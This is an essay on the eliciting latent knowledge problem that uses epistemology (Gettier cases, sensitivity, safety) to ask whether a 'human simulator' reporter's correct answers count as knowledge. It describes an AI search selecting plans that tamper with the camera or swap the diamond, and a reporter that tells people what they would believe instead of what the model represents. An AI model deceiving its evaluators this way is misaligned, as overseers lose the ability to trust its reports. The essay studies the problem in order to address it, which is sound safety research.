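# The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge: correct answers for the wrong reasons

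## The vault, the predictor and the two reporters

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check its answers. The standard statement of the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a system that learns to answer questions from human-labelled examples. The system might learn to translate its own internal model of the world into human terms, or it might learn to work out what a person would believe and give that as its answer. Both methods produce the same answers whenever the person would be right.

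So a system could answer correctly for what look like the wrong reasons. Philosophers have argued since 1963 about a similar problem, beliefs that are well supported but true only by luck, and most of them don't count such beliefs as knowledge. Whether the AI problem is a case of the philosophical one depends on the details of both. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train language models under evaluators of varying quality, still starts from ARC's original pair of possible learners.

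### The SmartVault

ARC's toy scenario is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators that can combine in complicated ways to stop a robbery. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the actuators well enough to protect the diamond, so they have an AI system operate them.

The core of the system is the predictor, a trained model that takes the camera's observations so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video people would rate highly. In practice, another model learns to imitate these ratings. People only need to say whether they like the predicted video, so they don't have to understand the plan.

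The search can go wrong because it selects plans by the picture alone. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal produces a good picture, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false image. The search doesn't favour the first plan over the others, so it can choose a deceptive one even if no part of the system is malicious.

One could install more cameras, or have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough. Something is also badly wrong with a security system if its owners must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system itself. The researchers would rather ask the system whether the video shows what is really happening in the room. If evaluators could get an honest answer, they could reject every plan that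 gets a "no" without needing to understand how the tampering worked.

### Why the predictor must represent tampering

Asking only helps if there is something inside the predictor to elicit. ARC argues that there is. Suppose a plan replaces the camera feed with a stored picture halfway through, so the video no longer shows the room. In similar plans, the feed stays live and the video shows the pedestal becoming empty. To predict the video correctly in both cases, the predictor must compute something that differs between them, which is its representation of the tampering.

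To make this exact, ARC assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The net gives the probability of each variable's possible values once the variables pointing into it are fixed, and together these probabilities determine the probability of every combination of values. In the predictor's net, the action sequence is at the top and the two parts of the video are at the bottom. The variables in between can be anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire.

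The predictor takes the actual actions *a* and the earlier part of the video *v₁* as given. It computes the joint probability P(*z*, *v₂* | *a*, *v₁*), where *v₂* is the later part of the video and *z* is everything in between, and outputs its prediction for *v₂*. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to show up somewhere in the probabilities over *z*.

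The argument is stronger for the tampering than for the diamond. Once a stored picture is running, the video no longer depends on where the diamond is, and a predictor could in principle get every frame right without tracking the diamond. Tracking it would help if the theft can leave traces on camera later, as in one of ARC's examples, where a fake screen eventually rips. ARC assumes that the predictor represents the theft, which seems fair for a system that models robbers in any detail.

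Christiano and colleagues at ARC use the Bayes net as a test case. They expect real predictors to be messier, with heuristics and several kinds of reasoning mixed together. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so a method that fails on this simple predictor does not meet their goal.

### How the two reporters work

ARC adds a reporter, an extra part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. People train it with questions they have answered themselves.

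In this setup, the people also reason with a Bayes net. It has variables such as "Where is the diamond?", with values like "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A person who labels a training example sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers the probabilities of the variables' values, and uses the relevant variables to answer the question.

ARC hopes to get a reporter called the direct translator. It starts from the probabilities the predictor has already computed for its own variables. For each human variable, it then applies a function that turns the relevant predictor variables into a human value. Suppose the predictor has no variable for "the diamond's location" but has one for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator searches these points for the diamond, checks which of the human options covers that spot, and sets the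 human variable accordingly. It then answers from the human variables a person would have consulted.

ARC can't say what these functions should be in general. The rough idea is that the predictor's variables and human variables each correspond to reality in some way, and translation joins the two correspondences. This is clear enough in the diamond example, but it may not be for a predictor with very alien variables.

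The human simulator instead copies only the actions, the earlier part of the video and the *predicted* later part from the predictor. It runs human inference on these to get the probabilities a person would assign after seeing them, and bases its answer on those probabilities. Its answer about the diamond can still depend on the predictor's representation of the diamond, but only through the predicted video. That connection holds while the camera works and is lost if someone replaces the feed.

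In the hidden-theft case, someone has replaced the camera feed and the diamond is gone. The direct translator finds the theft among the predictor's variables and reports that the diamond is missing. The human simulator runs human inference on a video of a diamond on its pedestal and a list of actions no person could understand, and reports that the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues describe the translator as filling in what the human *should* believe and the simulator as filling in what the human *would* believe.

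They also wrote both reporters as short programs for a miniature universe, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor there reasons about individual cells, and its internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The inhabitants never see a cell. They see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, for instance a thing of size five that moves diagonally. Someone asks how likely it is that a given object is at a given place and time. The translator computes

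Σ_c P(*c*) · M(*c*)

where *c* runs over the cell histories, P(*c*) is the predictor's probability for that history, and M(*c*) is 1 if the cell pattern that makes up the object is at that place and time, and 0 if it isn't. The simulator computes

Σ_c P(*c*) · Σ_o H(*o* | *n*(*c*)) · N(*o*)

Here *n*(*c*) stands for the block counts that history *c* would produce. H(*o* | *n*(*c*)) is the probability that an inhabitant who saw those counts would give to *o*, a history described in terms of objects. N(*o*) is 1 if *o* puts the object at the right place and time.

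Both sums use the predictor's probabilities, but in the simulator's sum a cell history matters only through its counts. Two histories with the same counts therefore lead the human to the same conclusion, even if one contains the object and the other doesn't. This is a precise version of the replaced camera feed example.

### Why training can't tell them apart

The obvious way to train a reporter is on situations that people fully understand. ARC imagines a weak AI system operating the vault, with plans simple enough for a person to follow from the actions and the video. Training then adjusts the reporter to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels.

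When the plan is easy to follow, the camera works and the diamond is there, a person correctly labels the example "yes". The human simulator outputs "yes" because it computes what that person would believe. The direct translator also outputs "yes", because the predictor has correctly modeled what happened. If people label only examples they understand, and the predictor models those examples correctly too, both reporters match every label in the set and have the same loss.

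It doesn't help to include some tampering. If the weak system clumsily covers the camera, the person sees this and labels it as tampering, and both reporters agree. The examples that would separate them are those in which a person would be fooled, and these are exactly the ones for which the person can't supply a correct label. (If people mislabel some of the data, matters get worse, since the simulator copies the mistakes and scores better than the translator.)

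Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible at first sight, though not guaranteed, that training would find the translator, because the predictor already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. A loss that depends only on the answers can't distinguish between two reporters that give the same answers, so other features of the training process determine which one it finds. If it finds the simulator, the search will again reward plans that fool people.

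### Honesty and truthfulness

ARC wants the reporter to be honest, which is different from being truthful. An answer is honest if it states what the system considers most probable, and truthful if what it states is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on a linesman to report whether a player is offside. The linesman does his best but sometimes gets it wrong, and his mistake misleads even a capable referee. When the referee then announces what he believes, he is honest but not truthful, because his call is false.

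*Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, and "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. A system with both properties states only what is true, so it is truthful. The referee lacks the second property. A direct translator can be in the same position. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the people, the translator will wrongly say that the diamond is safe, even though it has done what ARC asks of it.

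A statement can also be true but dishonest, and this case matters more for the human simulator. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty in language models separately from accuracy, counts a statement as a lie when it contradicts the belief that the testers have elicited from the model, even if the statement is true. If a model contradicts its own false belief on a yes-or-no question, its answer will be true, but the benchmark will still score it as a lie. Tests that measure only factual correctness miss such lies. *Representation Engineering* (2023) points out that these tests don't show whether a model that answered wrongly lacked the information or misreported it. They also don't show whether a right answer matches what the model believes.

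Comparing statements with beliefs is an improvement, but it isn't enough to identify the translator. The human simulator's "yes" in the plain case agrees with what the predictor represents, and its other answers on the training set do too. Judged one answer at a time, the human simulator meets the condition for honesty on the training set as well as the translator does, and it fails the condition only in situations that people can't label.

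### Knowledge and luck

Epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, also deals with people being right for the wrong reasons. It usually starts from an analysis in which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it, for example by good evidence. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of William, who flips a coin and is confident, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does, but he didn't know that it would.

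Edmund Gettier, in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), argued that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but it is true because of the number of coins in his own pocket, and he based it on a count of the coins in Jones's.

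Philosophers now call a belief of this kind a Gettier case. It is true and justified, but it is not knowledge because it is true by luck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, the justification in such cases is good but fallible, and some odd circumstance makes the belief true anyway. Nearly all epistemologists accept that Smith lacks knowledge, but they have not agreed on what condition must be added to truth, belief and justification to explain why.

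Bertrand Russell described a simpler example before Gettier did, though he didn't use it to start the same argument. Someone looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is running, just when its hands happen to show the right time. The person has a true belief about the time and an ordinary reason for it, since clocks are usually right. But the hands would have been in the same position an hour earlier or later.

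## Whether the human simulator's correct answers are a Gettier case

A camera can fail in the way Russell's clock did. Suppose a thief replaces the SmartVault's camera feed with a stored picture of the diamond on its pedestal, but then fails to get the diamond out of the room. Anyone who watches the screen will correctly believe the diamond is there, but the screen would have shown the same picture if the theft had succeeded.

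The table compares this case with three others. In each, someone asks the reporter whether the diamond is in the room, and the predictor represents the diamond's location correctly.

| Case | Plan | Camera | Diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Easy to follow | Works | There | "Yes" (true) | "Yes" (true) |
| Hard-plan | Too complex to follow | Works | There | "Yes" (true) | "Yes" (true) |
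| Stored-picture | Too complex to follow | Shows a stored picture | There, because the theft fails | "Yes" (true) | "Yes" (true) |
| Hidden-theft | Too complex to follow | Shows a stored picture | Gone | "No" (true) | "Yes" (false) |

The simulator's answer in the hidden-theft case is false, so it is an ordinary error, not a Gettier case. Most epistemologists hold that nobody can know something false, although people sometimes talk as if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of spectators who "knew" that the home team would lose, until it came back and won in the final seconds. The vault's owners might likewise say that they knew the diamond was safe until they opened the door. The philosopher Allan Hazlett takes such remarks as evidence that "knows" doesn't require truth, but most other philosophers treat them as exaggeration.

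The answer in the stored-picture case is true, and the case has the same structure as the stopped clock. A camera is a good but fallible guide to a room, as a clock is to the time. In both cases, the instrument is no longer connected to what it is supposed to show, the viewer doesn't know this, and the reading happens to be correct. Roderick Chisholm's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is even closer because it also has a decoy. Someone sees a dog disguised as a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and there is one, hidden behind a hill. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a similar case around 770, in which people looking for water on a hot day see a mirage, walk up to it and find water under a rock.

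Gettier cases combine bad luck with good. In the vault, the bad luck is that the replaced feed misleads the viewer, and the good luck is that the thief fails, which makes the viewer's belief true anyway. If the stored-picture and hidden-theft cases differ only in what happens off camera, the human simulator receives the same actions and video in both, so it must give the same answer. Whether that answer is true depends only on where the diamond is.

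This verdict doesn't extend to all of the simulator's correct answers. In the plain case, the person whose beliefs the simulator works out would know that the diamond is there, and the simulator's "yes" copies that knowledge. The training set contains only situations that people understand, so the simulator gets its perfect score there without any of its answers being a Gettier case for the simulated person. The Gettier reading can therefore apply at most outside the training set.

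The hard-plan case is more difficult to classify. The camera works, and the video shows a diamond because there is one. But a person who can't follow the plan can't tell it from plans that would produce the same video without the diamond. In a similar example from Alvin Goldman, Henry drives through an area full of barn facades and happens to look at a real barn. Almost all epistemologists deny that he knows he is seeing a barn, though some of them don't count this as a genuine Gettier case. Henry's eyes work normally, as the camera does. But he could easily have been mistaken, which the condition called safety is meant to rule out.

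Calling a reporter's answer a Gettier case does not explain what is wrong with it, because the label covers very different examples. Turri, in *Knowledge Judgments in “Gettier” Cases*, reviews what cognitive scientists found when they tested philosophers' claims about such examples. Some were obvious cases of ignorance and others were obvious cases of knowledge.

### Whose belief is in question

A Gettier case needs a belief, and it isn't obvious who has one when a reporter answers "yes". The simulated person is hypothetical. Perhaps nobody has watched the video, and the simulator has only predicted what someone would believe if they did. In that case, the belief must belong to the reporter or to the user who asks the question.

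A reporter is a trained part of a model, and it may have no beliefs. If so, it knows nothing on the traditional analysis, and its correct answers can't be Gettier cases either, because a Gettier case requires a justified true belief. Colin Radford questioned whether knowledge requires belief, using the example of Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gives the right date for Queen Elizabeth's death and answers most of the other questions correctly. Radford thought that Albert knew the date without believing it. Even if Radford was right, his example gives little support to the claim that the reporter knows its answers, because Albert learned the date, never forgot it, and lacks only confidence.

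A more promising reply is to loosen the notion of belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI systems in terms of "generalized propositional attitudes", which are states that represent something as true, or as a goal, whether or not the system has a mind. His simplest example is a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Such a state can be accurate by luck. If the sensor sticks at 60 while the room happens to be at 60, the thermostat is right in the same way as the stopped clock.

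But the person who looks at the stopped clock is in a Gettier case, not the clock. Generalised attitudes make sense of the idea that a reporter can be accurate by luck, but they don't show that the reporter has the kind of justified belief that Gettier wrote about.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more. They propose four standards for whether an internal state of a language model is belief-like, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

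- Accuracy: the state mostly matches the facts on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and the rules of probability, and it stays the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: one method of reading the state works across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

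Herrmann and Levinstein had language models in mind and did not apply their standards to the vault. The human simulator has a variable for the diamond's location, which it fills in with what a person would believe. By their standards, this variable does surprisingly well. It is accurate on every question that people can check, since a person would get those right, and it is about as coherent as human beliefs are. The simulator uses the same kind of human inference on every subject and bases its answers on the result, so changing the variable would change the answer. A reporter may therefore have something like a belief.

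It is harder to say what the belief would be about. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a test of accuracy has to use settled facts, where many other properties, such as "being true and believed by most Westerners", coincide with truth. They argue that coherence doesn't exclude such properties either.

Herrmann and Levinstein have also seen the problem in practice. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes, small separate models that read a language model's internal state, to tell true statements from false ones. The datasets contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that matched truth on the original data but not on slightly different sentences.

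The human simulator's variable may represent what a person would believe rather than where the diamond is. Chalmers describes two kinds of principle that philosophers use to decide what a state represents. According to one kind, information principles, the answer depends on what the state correlates with under the relevant conditions, which could be those of training. During training, the simulator's variable correlates perfectly with both the diamond's location and what a person would believe about it, so those correlations don't settle which one it represents. If the relevant conditions also include the hidden-theft case, only the correlation with human belief is still perfect.

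Use principles appeal instead to the state's effects. The variable makes the reporter say "yes" to a question about the diamond, which is some reason to think it represents the diamond. But it would have the same effect in a system built to predict people's answers. According to Chalmers, it is widely believed that neither kind of principle gives a complete theory by itself.

The variable is more naturally read as representing what a person would believe. If the simulator knows anything, then, it knows that a person would think the diamond is there. A person would think so in all four cases, even when the diamond is gone, and the simulator is right about this because it has carried out the person's inference correctly, not by accident. This objection to the Gettier reading therefore succeeds for the reporter itself.

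But the user asked about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues count a model as understanding a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. A human simulator could do this. Whatever the simulator's internal variable represents, the user takes "yes" as an answer to the question as people understand it, and forms a belief about the diamond.

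### The false step in the user's reasoning

Suppose the user reasons like this:

1. The reporter has answered every question that people could check, and every answer was right.
2. So the reporter conveys what the predictor represents.
3. The reporter says that the diamond is there, so the predictor represents it as being there.
4. The predictor is accurate, so the diamond is there.

If the reporter is a human simulator, step 2 is false, but the conclusion is still true in the hard-plan and stored-picture cases. Smith's reasoning in Gettier's article had the same form. He inferred from the president's assurance that Jones would get the job, which was false, and from that he inferred a true belief about whoever would get it. This parallel is the strongest argument for the Gettier reading. It doesn't depend on any claim about reporters' minds, and it applies even when the camera works.

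A Gettier case also requires the belief to be justified, and it isn't clear that the record justifies step 2. Let R be the record of correct answers, T the hypothesis that the reporter is a direct translator, and S the hypothesis that it is a human simulator. Bayes' theorem gives

P(T | R) / P(S | R) = [P(R | T) / P(R | S)] × [P(T) / P(S)]

If people labelled every example correctly and the predictor was also right about them, a translator and a simulator were both certain to produce this record of correct answers. P(R | T) and P(R | S) are then both 1, so the record is no evidence for a translator over a simulator, though it does rule out many bad reporters.

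A user who understands this but accepts step 2 because of the record alone has an unjustified belief, which is closer to William's confidence about his coin than to a Gettier case. But a user might have another reason to expect a translator, such as that translation seems the most natural way to use what the predictor has already computed. Or the user may never have heard of human simulators, and may trust the reporter as people trust any source that has always been right. Philosophers generally accept that Smith was justified even though he didn't consider that the president might be mistaken. The Gettier reading therefore fits an ordinary user better than an ELK researcher.

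In 1963, the year of Gettier's article, Michael Clark proposed to repair the traditional analysis by looking at a belief's grounds. Philosophers call this repair the "no false lemmas" condition, where a lemma is an intermediate conclusion. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, someone knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, their belief is justified, and their justification doesn't rest on any false belief.

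Clark wrote about people's beliefs in general, not about AI, but his condition is straightforward to apply to the vault. The user of a human simulator relies on step 2, which is false, and so doesn't know that the diamond is there. The user of a direct translator can reason the same way from the same record, but for that user step 2 is true, so the condition doesn't rule out knowledge. The condition therefore separates the two users even though they have observed exactly the same things.

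But it excludes too much as it stands. In one example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith is wrong about the Ford, but he is sitting in a café in Barcelona with Brown, so he knows that one of the two is true. The plain case is similar if the user also watches the video and follows the plan, because the user then doesn't need their false belief about the reporter.

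The obvious amendment is to require only that the justification not depend *essentially* on a false belief. The user then has knowledge in the plain case. The user doesn't have it in the hard-plan case, where they can't follow the plan, or in the stored-picture case, where they have only the reporter's word that the video is genuine, because the false belief is essential in both.

But Brian Skyrms described a case in which all the evidence is true and the belief is still lucky. Pete knows that Sure-Fire matches have always lit when struck, so he believes that the one in his hand will light. It is the first defective Sure-Fire match ever, and striking it wouldn't produce enough heat to light it. A burst of "Q-radiation" lights it just as he strikes it. A user can similarly reason that the reporter has always been right, so it is right this time. This user has no theory about how the reporter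 works, and so no false one. In the stored-picture case, the resulting belief is as lucky as Pete's.

Both of them may be tacitly assuming, falsely, that this case is like the earlier ones. But people tacitly assume many false things, and if every such assumption ruled out knowledge, much of what we ordinarily know would not count as knowledge.

The condition also depends too much on how the user reasons. In the stored-picture case, the simulator's answer comes from a picture that would have been the same with or without the diamond, however the user reasons. Even where the condition gives the right result, it does so because step 2 is true of one reporter and false of the other. This presupposes the idea of a reporter that conveys what the predictor represents, which is what needs explaining.

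Some philosophers avoid depending on the user's reasoning by looking at facts the user doesn't know. They define a defeater as a true proposition that would destroy a person's justification if it were added to their evidence, and they hold that a person has knowledge only if there is no defeater. Pete's defeater is that the match is defective, and the user's defeater in the stored-picture case is that the screen shows a stored picture. This condition applies whether the user has a theory of the reporter or just trusts its record.

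Some defeaters are misleading. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson imagined a witness who sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother has said that he was thousands of miles away and that his identical twin was in the library. If the witness learned only this, they would no longer be justified in believing that Tom was the thief. But the mother is delusional and there is no twin, and the witness seems to have known all along that Tom was the thief. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, defeasibility theorists don't agree on a definition of defeaters that handles such cases.

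The user of a direct translator is in the witness's position. If this user learned only that the screen shows a stored picture, they could reasonably stop trusting the reporter, since its whole record comes from cases in which people could see what was happening. If they also learned that the reporter is a direct translator, they could trust it again. A defeasibility theory must therefore count the stored picture as a misleading defeater for this user and a real one for the user of a human simulator. Justifying that would require appealing to the difference between the reporters, so the theory has the same problem as the false-lemma condition.

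### Two links at which luck can enter

For the user to learn about the diamond, information about it must pass from the world to the predictor, and then from the predictor to the report. At either step, a correct result can be due to luck.

In the stored-picture case, the link from the world to the predictor is sound. The predictor has modelled the failed theft and represents the diamond as still in the room. The simulator's "yes" matches this representation but doesn't come from it. Such an answer is *unanchored*, meaning that it doesn't depend on the predictor's own representation of the matter in question, whether or not it is correct. The simulator's answers in the plain and hard-plan cases are anchored, because a working camera connects them to that representation through the predicted video.

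The translator can also report faithfully what the predictor represents when the predictor's link to the world has failed. Suppose a thief fools the predictor as well as the people, so that it wrongly represents the vault as undisturbed, with the diamond on its pedestal. The thief then drops the diamond on the way to the door and runs. The predictor still represents the diamond as being in the room, and the translator reports this. The translator's answer is honest and true, but the predictor was right only because the thief happened to drop the diamond.

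An honest translator can therefore report something that is true only by luck. A condition that excluded all luck would reject this answer along with the simulator's, although the translator has done everything ELK requires. Anyone who uses an epistemologist's condition to define honest reporting has to apply it to the link between predictor and report, with the predictor's representation in place of the facts.

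An answer can be true even when both links fail. If the predictor wrongly represents the diamond as stolen and the camera as showing a stored picture, the simulator will still say that the diamond is there, and it will be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a similar human case among its kinds of epistemic luck, in which a speaker means to mislead but unwittingly tells the truth. The simulator doesn't intend to mislead, but its answer is true in the same way, because it departs from a false representation.

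By the standard that Christiano and colleagues set for themselves, only the hidden-theft case counts as a failure. To show that a training method doesn't work, a critic has to describe a case where the answer is unambiguously wrong even though the model understands the question and knows the right answer. The stored-picture answer is right, so it doesn't qualify. This standard is sensible for people who want to prevent disasters. But the simulator produces both answers in the same way from the same video, so an account of what is wrong with the false answer should also apply to the true one.

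Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives a reason to doubt that such answers are Gettier cases. His main example, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues, is a model that detects Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The positive and negative training images came from different collections, and the model partly learned to tell the collections apart, for instance by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It may therefore be right about a patient for a reason unrelated to Covid.

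In the stopped-clock case, the luck comes from the environment, since reading clocks is a good method, whereas in the x-ray case the method itself depends on luck. Vandenburgh thinks this may make the x-ray case more like a belief based on purely statistical evidence. In a standard example, a court must decide whether the Blue Bus company is liable for a bus crash, knowing only that the company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The company is probably responsible, but the court doesn't know this, since the figure has no direct connection with this particular crash. Vandenburgh adds that a model can be reliable for similarly unhelpful reasons. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever detects it will nearly always be right.

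Much of this applies to the human simulator. It relies on the video because of how it works, not because of an odd event. When nobody can follow the plan, the user learns little more from its "yes" than that the video looks good. The chance that the "yes" is right is then roughly the proportion of such plans that really keep the diamond safe. If that proportion is 80%, the user's evidence is much like the court's.

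Whether the objection succeeds depends on whose belief one considers. A simulated person who looks at the screen in the stored-picture case uses a good method in a bad environment, as in the stopped-clock case. For a user who relies on the simulator for one plan after another, the method itself is at fault, and Vandenburgh's comparison with statistical evidence fits better. The replaced feeds may not even be accidents, since the search picks plans by their pictures, in which case only the thief's failure would be luck.

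Vandenburgh denies that the believer has knowledge in either kind of case, so which kind this is doesn't affect whether the user knows, but it does affect the remedy. Better cameras would help with a bad environment, while a bad method calls for a different reporter.

### Describing the fault without knowledge

Underdetermination can also explain the problem without any theory of knowledge, since the training data fit both reporters equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* likens the choice between them to a coin flip. Machine-learning researchers study related failures as goal misgeneralisation. On this view, the human simulator is a normal hazard of learning from limited data.

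Underdetermination explains well why training might produce a simulator, but it applies equally to the translator, since the data don't single out either one. If something like a coin flip decides between them, a user who ends up with a translator has also been lucky, much as Henry was lucky to look at a real barn. Yet the translator's answer in the stored-picture case comes from the predictor's representation of the diamond, and the simulator's doesn't. Underdetermination doesn't capture this difference, because it concerns which of two rules the data support rather than how a system arrived at a particular correct answer.

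The objection is still partly right. One can state the difference without the word "knowledge", by asking whether the answer depends on what the predictor represents about the diamond. This question about the system has an answer even if reporters have no beliefs and users don't know anything. But "depends" is vague. In the plain case, the simulator's answers also depend on the predictor's representation, by way of the video. Epistemologists have spent decades trying to say which kinds of dependence on the facts are good enough, and even someone who doesn't care whether the result counts as knowledge can try their proposals on the link between predictor and report.

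## The view that tracking separates the reporters: sensitivity and safety

One way to explain dependence on the facts is by what would have happened if the facts had been different. In 1981, Robert Nozick turned this idea into a condition on knowledge. Someone knows a proposition P by a certain method only if, had P been false, they would not have believed P by that method. Philosophers call such a belief sensitive and describe it as tracking the truth. In the notation of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the condition is

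¬P □→ ¬B(P)

where ¬ means "not", B(P) means that the person believes P, and □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". To evaluate it, one considers the possible situations in which P is false and picks those most similar to the actual one. A person who sees a tree in their garden wouldn't believe in it if nobody had planted one, so the belief is sensitive. The person who reads the right time from a stopped clock would have believed the same thing an hour later, so that belief isn't.

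The method matters because people often have more than one way to reach a belief. In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, relatives would have told her that he was fine, and she would still have believed it, but because of what they said rather than what she saw.

In 1999, Ernest Sosa proposed a condition called safety:

B(P) □→ P

Safety requires that if the person were to believe P, P would be true. This is the contrapositive of Nozick's condition, but the two aren't equivalent, because a counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive is false. In David Lewis's example, it can be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga hadn't gone, Boris still wouldn't have gone.

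On Lewis's rules, every true belief would satisfy Sosa's formula, because the closest situation to the actual one is the actual one itself. Sosa means the stronger claim that P is true in all nearby situations in which the person believes it by the same method. Duncan Pritchard started from luck. On his 2005 account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a true belief is lucky if it is false in most nearby situations in which the person forms it in the same way. He later held that a belief is safe if, among the nearby situations in which the person forms it in the same way, it is true in most of them and in all the very close ones.

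None of these philosophers was writing about reporters, but we can apply their conditions to them by replacing B(P) with R(P), where R(P) means that the reporter answers that P is true.

### The three cases in which both reporters are right

Suppose the camera works and the diamond is in the room. The human simulator's "yes" is then both sensitive and safe. It is sensitive because, if someone had taken the diamond in an ordinary way, the video would have shown an empty pedestal and a person watching would have concluded that the diamond was gone. It is safe because, in the nearby situations where the simulator says "yes", a working camera is showing a real diamond. The direct translator's "yes" also meets both conditions, because the predictor would have represented the theft.

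This verdict assumes an ordinary thief. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who tampers with the camera first and then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. If he is the only thief near the vault, the diamond can go missing only when the camera shows a false picture. The simulator's "yes" is then insensitive even on a day when nobody has touched the camera.

In the stored-picture case, the simulator's answer is insensitive because the screen would have shown the same diamond if the theft had succeeded. Whether the answer is also unsafe depends on how close the theft came to succeeding. Pritchard treats luck as a matter of degree, so a person is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses by a centimetre than by a metre. Similarly, the simulator's answer came much closer to being false if the thief dropped the diamond in the doorway than if the thief found it bolted to a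 block of steel.

The bolted diamond is a problem for safety. The simulator's answer is true in every nearby situation, but only because the diamond can't easily be moved, not because of the stored picture. Sosa's condition has the same problem with mathematics. If someone believes that 42 × 17 = 714 because of a coin toss, the belief still counts as safe, since there is no possible situation in which it is false.

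Pritchard's remedy is to require that the same method wouldn't easily have produced a false belief in any other proposition. The coin might have led the person to believe that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. If asked whether the camera is showing what is happening in the vault, the simulator will falsely say "yes", and it reaches this answer in the same way as its answer about the diamond. With this amendment, the simulator's answer about the diamond fails the safety condition even when the diamond is bolted down. The sensitivity condition needs no amendment here, because if the diamond had somehow gone, the picture would still have shown it.

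The translator's answer in the stored-picture case is sensitive and safe as long as the predictor would have represented a successful theft.

### Which situations count as close

In the hard-plan case, whether the simulator meets both conditions depends on what is allowed to vary. If the plan stays the same and one small thing goes wrong, such as an actuator jamming, the camera still works and would show any theft, so the simulator meets both. The result may differ if we also consider other plans the search could have chosen.

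Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans, all too complex for people to follow.

| What the plan leads to | Number of plans | Human simulator | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theft that shows on camera | 9,800 | "No" | Yes |
| The diamond stays safe | 100 | "Yes" | Yes |
| A theft behind a false picture | 100 | "Yes" | No |

The simulator is right about 9,900 of the plans, or 99%. But it answers "yes" for only 200, and half of those answers are false.

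If someone picked a plan at random, the simulator would do well on sensitivity and badly on safety. The diamond is gone in 9,900 of the plans, and the simulator answers "no" in 9,800 of those, so it would almost certainly have answered "no" if the diamond had been gone. Safety concerns only the situations in which the simulator answers "yes", and half of those answers are wrong.

Alvin Goldman described a person whose belief is also sensitive but unsafe. Mary has an unreliable thermometer that happens to correctly show her temperature as 38°C. In the nearest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, but it is unsafe because she could easily have used the same thermometer and formed a false belief.

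However, the SmartVault searches for a good picture instead of picking plans at random, so it will choose one of the 200 plans that have one. If the diamond had been gone in the chosen plan, that plan would have been one of the 100 that hide the theft, and the simulator would still have said "yes". The search therefore makes the simulator's answer insensitive as well as unsafe. The simulator would score 99% on a test of all 10,000 plans, but it is right only half the time on the plans that anyone would carry out.

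A hidden theft can count as close to the hard-plan case even though the camera, the thief and the pedestal would all have to be different. These differences all follow from a single one, which is that the search returned another plan with an equally good picture. Grundmann (2020), in *Saving safety from counterexamples*, argues against measuring distance by the number of facts that differ. By that measure, it could never be true that a nuclear inferno would have followed if Nixon had pressed the button.

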